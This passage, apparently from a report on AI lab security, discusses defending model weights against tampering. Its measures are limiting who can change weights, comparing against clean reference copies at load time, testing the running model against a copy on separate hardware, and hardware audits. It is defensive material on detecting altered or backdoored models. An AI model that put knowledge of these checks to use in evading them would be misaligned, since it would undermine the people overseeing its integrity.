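For protecting a model from alteration, restricting who can change the weights is still the first priority, but limiting outgoing data comes last. At SL3, RAND recommends frequently comparing security software with a clean reference copy, and it notes that companies could extend this method to the rest of the system. A company could check the weights file this way each time it loads the model. This wouldn't detect a later change in GPU memory, so the company could also give the same test questions to the running model and to a copy on separate hardware, then compare the answers.

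Hardware audits and tamper protection rank last because of their cost, but a company that expects attacks from governments can't postpone them. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security features take years to develop and that customers can influence a chip only while its manufacturer is still designing it.
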